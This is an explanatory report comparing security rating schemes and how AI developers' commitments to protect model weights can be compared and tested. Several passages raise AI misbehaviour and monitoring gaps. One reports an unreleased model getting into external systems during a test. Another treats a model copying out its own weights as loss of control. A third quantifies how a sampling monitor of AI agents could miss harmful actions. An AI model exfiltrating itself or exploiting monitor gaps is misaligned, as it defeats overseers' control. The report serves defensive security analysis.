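The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal agencies. One of them, FIPS 140, covers cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store and use encryption keys. An AI developer might keep the encryption key for its weights in such a module.

Under the 2001 version, FIPS 140-2, accredited laboratories test a module in 11 areas, such as physical security, and rate it from 1 to 4 in each area that has levels. NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents* explains that the overall rating is the lowest of these area ratings. The module must also meet every requirement in the areas without levels.

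Suppose device A scores 2 for physical security and 3 for everything else, while device B scores 2 throughout. Both have an overall rating of 2. A developer that keeps the device in a guarded room would probably be better off with A, because the guards can make up for its lower physical security. FIPS 140-2 certificates list the area ratings alongside the overall rating, so the buyer can see the difference. NIST warns that a single area's rating may matter more than the overall rating, depending on where the module will be used. If Dean's estimate had also listed area ratings, readers could have seen which weakness kept companies at level 2.

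The current version, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), keeps the four levels and eleven areas. It warns that a module can conform to the standard and still be insecure. The related international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), gives the same warning and lets organisations choose a module by its overall rating or by its level in each area.

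FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, uses the highest rating because it measures harm. Agencies rate how much damage would result from a failure to keep information secret (confidentiality), correct (integrity) or usable (availability). Each of these three goals gets a rating of low, moderate or high. If a system holds several kinds of information, the highest rating for each goal applies to the whole system. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the system's overall rating is the highest of the three.

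In an example that Knox Systems takes from NIST, police investigation files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. The one high rating makes any system that holds them a high-impact system. An agency starts from that label when it selects controls, according to NIST (2004).

Using the lowest rating for protection and the highest for harm is cautious, but the highest harm rating can lead to the wrong controls. For example, theft of an archive of model weights would be a disaster, but losing access to it for a week might hardly matter. If a "high" rating leads the developer to keep extra backups at another site, the archive becomes more available, but there are also more copies to steal.

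### Keeping a list of levels

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the computers that control factories, power stations and other industrial sites. It defines four levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation:

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
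| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation |

Different parts of an industrial site can have different security levels. ISA (2020), the US version of one part of the series, requires the owner to divide the system into zones, assess the risk to each zone and to each connection between zones (which the series calls a conduit), and set a target level for each. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013) groups the technical requirements under seven headings, and a zone can have a different level for each heading.

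The standard illustrates this with two lists, one giving the target for a zone that runs an ordinary industrial process and one giving the capability of an engineer's workstation for a safety system. A rating of 0 means no specific requirement or protection.

| Requirement | Target for the zone | Capability of the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and authenticating users | 2 | 3 |
| Controlling what users may do | 2 | 3 |
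| System integrity | 0 | 2 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 3 |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | 0 |
| Timely response to events | 1 | 0 |
| Resource availability | 3 | 1 |

Each list adds up to 12, but the workstation would miss the zone's target on the last three requirements. Its extra confidentiality protection doesn't help a zone that mainly needs to keep running and to control where data flows. The owner would have to add separate protection for those three requirements or buy something else.

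These lists show which kind of protection is weak, but not which kind of attacker could exploit the weakness. Each number is still a level on a single scale, where attackers' resources, skill and motivation mostly rise together. A zone rated 3 for restricted data flow may or may not stop an unskilled employee with excellent access. To find out, an assessor would have to rate each of the seven requirements against each of the six attacker attributes, or 42 ratings per zone.

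### Splitting one scale into several

NIST's digital identity guidelines used to give each online service one "level of assurance", from 1 to 4. In 2017 the agency replaced that single level with three separate scales (NIST, 2017). The first covers identity proofing, which means checking who a person is when they sign up. The second covers authentication, which means checking that the person logging in is the same one. The third covers federation, where one organisation vouches for a user to another.

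Ubisecure, an identity software company, gives the example of an employee whose identity has been thoroughly checked but who logs in with only a password. On the new scales she might score 3 for proofing, 1 for authentication and 2 for federation. Under the old system, the password would have put her at the lowest level, which would not have reflected the thorough identity check.

NIST (2022) said the split lets agencies combine levels to suit their own risks and users, and collect less personal data. Under the single level, an agency that wanted strong logins also had to check everyone's identity thoroughly, and then protect the personal data it had collected. With separate scales, a service can require a strong login from people who never give their real names.

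The single level also hid a weakness. NIST found that a proper implementation of the old level 2 combined a level 2 identity check, at best, with a level 1 password. A presidential order forbids logins that weak where personal information is involved, so services at level 2 were insecure or broke the rules.

NIST lets agencies replace a required measure only if they show that the substitute deals with the same risk. For example, an agency can't check more databases instead of comparing a person's face with the photo on their identity card, because the databases can show that the card is genuine but not that it belongs to the person holding it. A similar rule would make a claim such as "roughly SL4" harder to abuse, since faster patching could no longer stand in for a missing two-person rule.

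NIST expected many services to choose the same level on all three scales, even though they could choose a different level on each, according to its guidelines as reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Determining Levels of Assurance*. It still kept the three scales in the revision it finalised in July 2025, according to ScrambleID.

SLSA, the framework for tracing how software was built, split its levels into separate tracks for a different reason. Before 2023, a project had to meet requirements on source code, builds, provenance and general security to reach any level. According to SLSA (2023), this made adoption cumbersome because a project got no recognition for better builds until it had improved everything else too. Each track now has its own levels. The build track's first three levels roughly match the old ones without the source code requirements, so a project can reach build level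 3 even if it controls its source code poorly.

Tracks also let SLSA grow without changing what earlier ratings mean. SLSA's *What's new* lists a source track among the additions in version 1.2. A later draft would bring SLSA, which began as a single scale, to four tracks by adding one for the platforms that build software and one for dependencies. The draft also adds a category called SLSA Verified Properties for controls that don't fit any level.

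Giving software projects credit for each improvement encourages them to start. It is a riskier way to describe security against theft, because the thief gets the same file whether it leaks through the best-protected route or the worst.

More scales also make it harder to compare two organisations. One is clearly better only if it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something. Suppose every rating is random and independent. With three scales of three levels, two organisations can be ranked or are exactly equal about 56% of the time:

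2 × (2/3)³ − (1/3)³ = 15/27

With seven requirements rated from 0 to 4, as in IEC 62443, the share of random pairs that can be ranked falls to about 6%. More pairs could be ranked in practice, because real ratings are not random and a careful company tends to be careful about most things. Still, a regulator that wants to compare developers has good reason to keep the list of requirements short.

### Describing the attacker first

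The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its security requirements on a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that operators of nuclear power plants and certain other sites must be able to defeat. Its public rule includes an assault by well-trained people who are willing to kill or be killed and who may enter at several points at once. An insider may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rule also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. Details such as the number of attackers are secret.

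This approach avoids a gap in RAND's scores, which rate each attack vector separately. Because the rule describes the armed group and the insider working together, an operator can't pass by stopping each in a separate exercise. A design basis threat for model weights could likewise include an employee who runs a criminal group's tools, or a supplier that must obey a foreign intelligence service.

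But the description limits what the operator prepares for. Under another US rule, nuclear power plants do not need special protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, and the state handles that defence itself. If AI developers copied this exemption, they would exclude the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are mainly meant to stop. A government could take over part of the defence, but somebody would then have to decide where the developer's duty ends.

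In 2007, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published a more general way to describe attackers, called the "generic threat matrix". It describes an attacker's commitment by intensity, stealth and time, and their resources by technical staff, cyber knowledge, physical ("kinetic") knowledge and access. Each combination corresponds to one of eight threat levels, with level 1 the most dangerous.

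The levels are not fully nested. A level 2 attacker can spend years or decades on an operation and has high physical knowledge but only medium cyber knowledge. A level 3 attacker has less time and less physical knowledge but high cyber knowledge. A defence that stops the level 2 attacker might therefore fail against the supposedly weaker level 3 attacker. Someone who hears only "level 2" and doesn't read the whole row will probably miss this and assume that level 3 is covered as well.

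Filling in a row of the matrix requires intelligence about real attackers, which a private company may not have. The matrix also has no column for legal reach. An analyst could record a court order as a high level of access, but that would put a government and a bribed administrator in the same cell, although they call for different defences.

### What carries over to model weights

| Rule | What it preserves | What it loses | What assessment takes |
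|---|---|---|---|
| Add points (Common Criteria) | The total effort an attack needs | The kind of effort | Analysis of each attack, and sometimes a trial attack |
| Take the lowest rating (FIPS 140) | The level of the weakest area | Which area is weak, unless the certificate lists them all | Laboratory tests in every area |
| Take the highest rating (FIPS 199) | The worst possible harm | Which goal needs protecting | Three judgements for each kind of information |
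| Keep a list (IEC 62443) | The level of each kind of protection in each zone | A simple ranking, and the kind of attacker | Up to seven ratings per zone |
| Split the scale (SP 800-63, SLSA) | Progress on each part | A verdict on the whole | A separate assessment for each scale |
| Describe the attackers (design basis threat) | Combinations of attackers | Attackers outside the description | Secret intelligence and realistic exercises |
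| List attributes, then assign a level (Sandia) | The attributes behind the level | Those attributes, if people quote only the level | Intelligence on each attacker |

Adding points is reasonable for attributes that can replace each other, such as money and skill. The total could describe how much effort a remote hacker needs. Legal reach and authorised access need separate scores, because a government or an employee may have them without any effort.

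Using the lowest rating as the overall score suits model weights because a thief needs only one open route. But hardly any developer could claim to withstand its own government, so including that rating would give nearly all of them an overall score of 0 and hide real differences in how they handle hackers and insiders. A developer could instead state that limitation separately and use the lowest of its other ratings.

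The highest rating is a good target when several models share the same machines. If one model could help somebody build a weapon, those machines need the protection that model requires, even if the other models are harmless. The developer could reduce the cost by moving the harmless models to other machines.

Zones would also suit AI developers. A research network can have a much tighter output-rate cap than a public service, so a single security level for the whole company would be wrong for at least one of them. Separate ratings for research, public service and backups would be more accurate, provided the developer finds every copy of the weights.

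NIST describes the main goal of security design as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. This works against thieves who want to make money, but it is a weaker assumption for model weights, because a state that sees a model as vital to its military may be willing to spend more than the model's commercial value.

The other assumption is that the product stays the same long enough to be tested. Common Criteria evaluators examine a specified configuration. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes how an accredited laboratory sends its results to a US and Canadian government programme, which reviews them before validating the module. This is practical for a bank card or an encryption device, but the systems around a frontier model change all the time, so a certificate for the whole system could be out of date before the laboratory finished its report.

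A developer could get lasting certificates for the parts that rarely change, such as encryption devices, door locks and the simple hardware that limits what leaves the protected network. The software that researchers rewrite every week would need repeated testing instead. Staff procedures would also need it, since people can stop following a two-person rule even when the software stays the same.

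## What do AI developers and rules promise, and how can it be tested?

An AI developer's systems change too often for a security certificate to stay valid for long, so outsiders mostly rely on what the company publishes about its own security. The most useful parts of these publications are the lists of attackers the company claims to stop and attackers it excludes from that claim.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 and its exclusions

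In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls, including a preliminary cap on outgoing data and a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. The goal is high protection against "most attackers".

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", as well as state-sponsored attacks that don't single out the company. It excludes "sophisticated insiders, state-compromised insiders, nation-state attackers" and hackers of similar ability. An appendix also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

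The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access rather than skill. Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access. It counts all other insiders as basic. A skilled hacker in the sales department without such access would therefore be a basic insider, and even a thief as clumsy as Linwei Ding would be sophisticated if he could request it.

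The attackers in an April 2026 case were closer to the basic kind. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several Claude models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the hole on the day it found out, and nobody accessed the weights, so the promise about weights held.

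Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded from its security promise were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. It looks bigger than that, because the promise no longer covered the people who can most easily copy the weights, and Anthropic first released a model under it that same month.

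Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop these people, but it still applies them. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

Anthropic's reason for the exclusions has also changed. In 2025 it argued that further tests should confirm that the model would not make the excluded groups much more dangerous. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons scientists, but the argument is weak for an insider, who could pass the weights to a terrorist group that ASL-3 is supposed to stop. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said instead that defending against such attackers takes more investment in security than it has made. By August, according to ai.rud.is, it had added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

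A promise that lists which attackers are in scope and which are out of scope doesn't settle the common case where attackers from both lists work together. For example, an in-scope criminal gang might bribe an out-of-scope engineer who can request access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under its own plans, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is only a recommendation for the industry, and it applies to models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

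Anthropic's recommendations for automated research go much further on insiders. Under them, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious staff with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this protection is needed but has not promised to provide it.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its promises. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, introduced a standard called Security Level 2+ for the risk that people misuse a model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, explains that the standard takes RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

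The additions address the insider threats that SL2 leaves open, and bring the standard close to stopping the attackers in SL3. But an outsider can't tell from "2+" how many of SL3's controls are included. One company could add background checks, another could remove everyone's direct access to the weights, and both could describe the result as SL2 with measures against insiders.

The two promises compare as follows. Where DeepMind's additions don't settle the matter, the entries use RAND's definition of SL2.

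| Attribute | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Google DeepMind, Security Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised access | Staff who cannot get to systems that process the weights. Those who can are excluded | Measures against insiders |
| Patience | Not stated | Several weeks under SL2. Not stated for the added attackers |
| Technical skill | Criminal groups and corporate spies. New zero-day attacks by states and about ten other groups are excluded | One capable professional under SL2, plus stronger non-state groups |
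| Physical reach | Office break-ins, device theft and coercion of staff are among the attacks considered | Not stated beyond SL2 |
| Legal reach | Not stated. State operations aimed at the company are excluded | Not stated. The added outsiders are non-state |
| Money | Organised crime, but not groups with state-level resources | "Well-resourced" non-state groups, with no amount |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. These earlier safeguards matter for theft because someone can steal a model months before its release.

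In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework after an unreleased model got into external systems during an internal test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The new measures include isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption for weights, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

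These measures are hard to place in the table because knowing what a control is doesn't establish which attackers it is meant to stop. OpenAI could make the same announcement whether it was preparing for criminals or for a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI describes the model itself more clearly than any other attacker. It monitors risky actions wherever its Astra model works as an agent, including in training and tests, and a warning triggers a security response. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, "loss of control" includes any autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. That would seem to include a model copying out its own weights.

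### European, Californian and White House rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others it expects. The measures against insiders include background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, and barriers that prevent a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems.

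This comes close to requiring an attacker profile, but developers decide for themselves whether the other attackers they expect include a state. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework, based mainly on the Code, with blanks for the developer to fill in. Two companies that use it could publish nearly identical frameworks, and the attackers named in the security goal would be one of the few parts worth comparing.

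California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law makes no exception for sophisticated insiders, but it sets no minimum standard for the defences, so a company could probably comply by publishing modest measures and carrying them out.

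| Attribute | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised access | Insiders must be part of the security goal | "Internal" parties |
| Patience | Not stated | Not stated |
| Technical skill | At least that of non-state outsiders | "External" parties, with no level of skill |
| Physical reach | Limits on physical access to machines that hold weights | Not stated |
| Legal reach | Not stated | Not stated |
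| Money | Not stated | Not stated |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts if it results in death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't appear to qualify, although a warning would be most useful at that stage.

Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone who wants to know everything the company has promised has to read both.

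In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but it is not yet known which attackers they will cover.

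### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft to defend against OC5 operations, which have about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and which Anthropic leaves out. They mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, since a model that can do this is worth more to a rival state than a chatbot.

The draft groups its requirements into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. Personnel security mainly protects against attackers with authorised access, and supply chain security mainly protects against patient ones. Network and machine security protect against technically skilled attackers. No stream is dedicated to attackers with legal reach, and the draft mentions the developer's own government mostly as a possible source of help.

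Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is an early draft that covers only work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. The draft supplements SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in that catalogue leave values blank, such as how often to review a list of approved programs. Where the draft gives no value, each organisation chooses its own, so two developers could both follow the draft and end up with quite different protection.

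The company would also approve its own Red Zones, the secure rooms for protected models, because the draft makes its chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority. This is practical while no outside body exists to accredit them, but the person deciding works for a company that wants the room open.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues list three open questions that could change the design. One is whether private vetting is good enough without government help. Another is whether anyone can reliably detect harmful content planted in outside data. The third is whether any long-distance connection can be secured against a state, even with several encryptors in a row. If none can, large transfers between sites have to travel on encrypted drives, and training one model across several data centres might become infeasible. They suggest that couriers could carry a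 day's worth of updates between sites, but call the idea speculative.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its public safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had not focused on equally strong physical security, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

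Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its policy recommends roughly SL4 for the industry at that point, but the main security goal in its roadmap, to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, is not due until July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is now building its own.

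### A test for each attribute

A promise to stop a particular attacker is only worth much if somebody imitates that attacker and fails. Security companies call the imitators a red team. No single exercise can imitate every kind of attacker, so a developer needs several:

| Attribute | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised access | Testers get an employee's laptop and account, and try to copy a decoy weights file | What a real employee could do with years of inside knowledge |
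| Patience | The company plants a harmless hidden program and waits to see who finds it | Operations longer than the test |
| Technical skill | Testers start with control of one layer and try to break the next | Flaws that only a state knows about |
| Physical reach | A team tries to enter the building and reach a machine | Attackers willing to use violence |
| Legal reach | Lawyers in each country work out who could receive an order, and the recipients rehearse one | What a court or a frightened executive would really do |
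| Money | A fake recruiter approaches staff, and the company counts the reports | Larger bribes, and real threats |

The choice of employee matters in the first test. In 2024 Anthropic planned exercises that simulated insiders, compromised software suppliers and physical break-ins. If the testers use the account of someone who cannot request access to the weights, they test the ASL-3 promise as written but learn nothing about the people it excludes, who can request access. A second exercise with a researcher's account would be more informative. A volunteer who works as a researcher would be better still, because she would know which requests people approve without checking them.

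Testers can check an output-rate cap directly by trying to move the decoy file out by every route they can find. Suppose a 1-terabyte model has a cap of 5% a year. If the testers get a gigabyte out in one day, that is about seven times the rate the cap allows. At that rate, a thief who needed only a tenth of the file could take it in 100 days instead of two years.

An attacker's patience and skill are the most expensive attributes to imitate in a test. Nobody will pay a team to spend three years earning promotion, and few testers have a zero-day they can use. The company can instead give testers the access such an attacker would eventually gain, such as a trusted maintainer's signing key or full control of one server. The exercise then shows what happens once an attacker has that access, but not how likely an attacker is to get it.

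Break-in exercises have to involve the guards without warning them, which is dangerous if the guards are armed, so someone in charge usually has to know about the exercise and be able to stop it. The useful measurement is the time from the first alarm to the guards' arrival, compared with the time the intruders need at the machine.

For hardware, the test is the random sample of chips described earlier, which can easily miss a handful of altered ones.

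Legal reach is the one attribute that can't be tested completely, because courts don't issue warrants for tests. A developer can still test the technical half by asking its cloud host to collect everything it could hand over under a legal order, then checking whether any of it can be decrypted without the developer's keys. If any of it can, legal arguments about jurisdiction won't protect the weights. The legal half has to be assessed in a written analysis, which will be out of date when the law changes.

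### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests and the testers fail every time. The chance of a clean record after *n* tests, if each has a probability *p* of a breach, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest breach rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten tests, this gives 26%. A system that lets in one attacker in four would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

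| Tests without a breach | Highest breach rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the testers succeed once in ten attempts, the limit rises to 39%. The company will fix the flaw they used, but the fix changes the system, so the company should start counting attempts again.

The row for two tests applies to a company that divides ten tests equally among authorised access, patience, skill, physical reach and money. With only two tests for each, the company could still have a breach rate of up to 78% against any one of them. Combining the ten results would hide this possible weakness.

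Dean defines a security level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt, which would take 59 tests without a breach to support. RAND uses the word "likely" instead. If that means better than even, five such tests are enough, provided the testers are as strong as the attacker. At SL4, that would mean five operations costing up to $10 million each. A single faithful test of SL5 could cost $1 billion, which makes running 59 of them impractical.

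Automation may help with part of this. Anthropic built an AI system that attacks the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In 24 comparisons with the best human entries in its reward programme, the system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the programme took weeks to months. A similar system could attack a company's software hundreds of times a year. But the same model will probably overlook the same flaw each time, so 300 runs would not amount to 300 independent tests. There is also no equivalent automated test for physical locks or for whether an employee could be tempted to help an attacker.

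The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real attacks. If every tester starts from a stolen laptop, even a perfect record is no evidence that the controls would stop an attack through a compromised chip.

### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders already check some of Anthropic's security. The company holds several certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and pays outside experts to attack its systems. Anthropic says that auditors who examined the first design for ASL-3 made important suggestions, but it does not list them. These checks can find real problems, but customers learn only that the checks took place.

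Redactions limit what the public can see of Anthropic's controls on its weights. The published version of its February 2026 list of ten controls marked one redaction, at the two-person rule. In the August report, ai.rud.is found caveats redacted for six of the ten, with no indication of which six. There is good reason to redact exceptions, since a list of them would help a thief, but readers can't tell whether the two-person rule applies to everyone.

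An assessor who sees the full text could solve this problem. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research. The reviewers see nearly all of the text and can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. However, the policy calls for reviewers with expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but doesn't call for anyone who knows how to break into a data centre.

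METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines one part of Anthropic's February report, and that part is not about theft. A METR employee also spent three weeks that spring attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This test is more relevant to weight security, because an agent might try to copy weights. Part of the monitoring system checks only 0.2% of the traffic. If an agent took 100 harmful actions there, and the system sampled each one independently, it would have an 18% chance of checking at least one.

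Outside evaluators gained wider access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

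These groups specialise in how AI models behave and work internally, so they probably don't carry out trial thefts of weights. Employee-like access could still reveal a lot about security. Someone who works inside the company for months will notice whether colleagues approve requests without reading them, or whether an exception to the two-person rule has become permanent. An assessor with security training could also run the decoy test.

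Under Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can already request an outside review of any section of a risk report, including the one on weight security. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire by the end of December could do similar work if the standards due in January include it.
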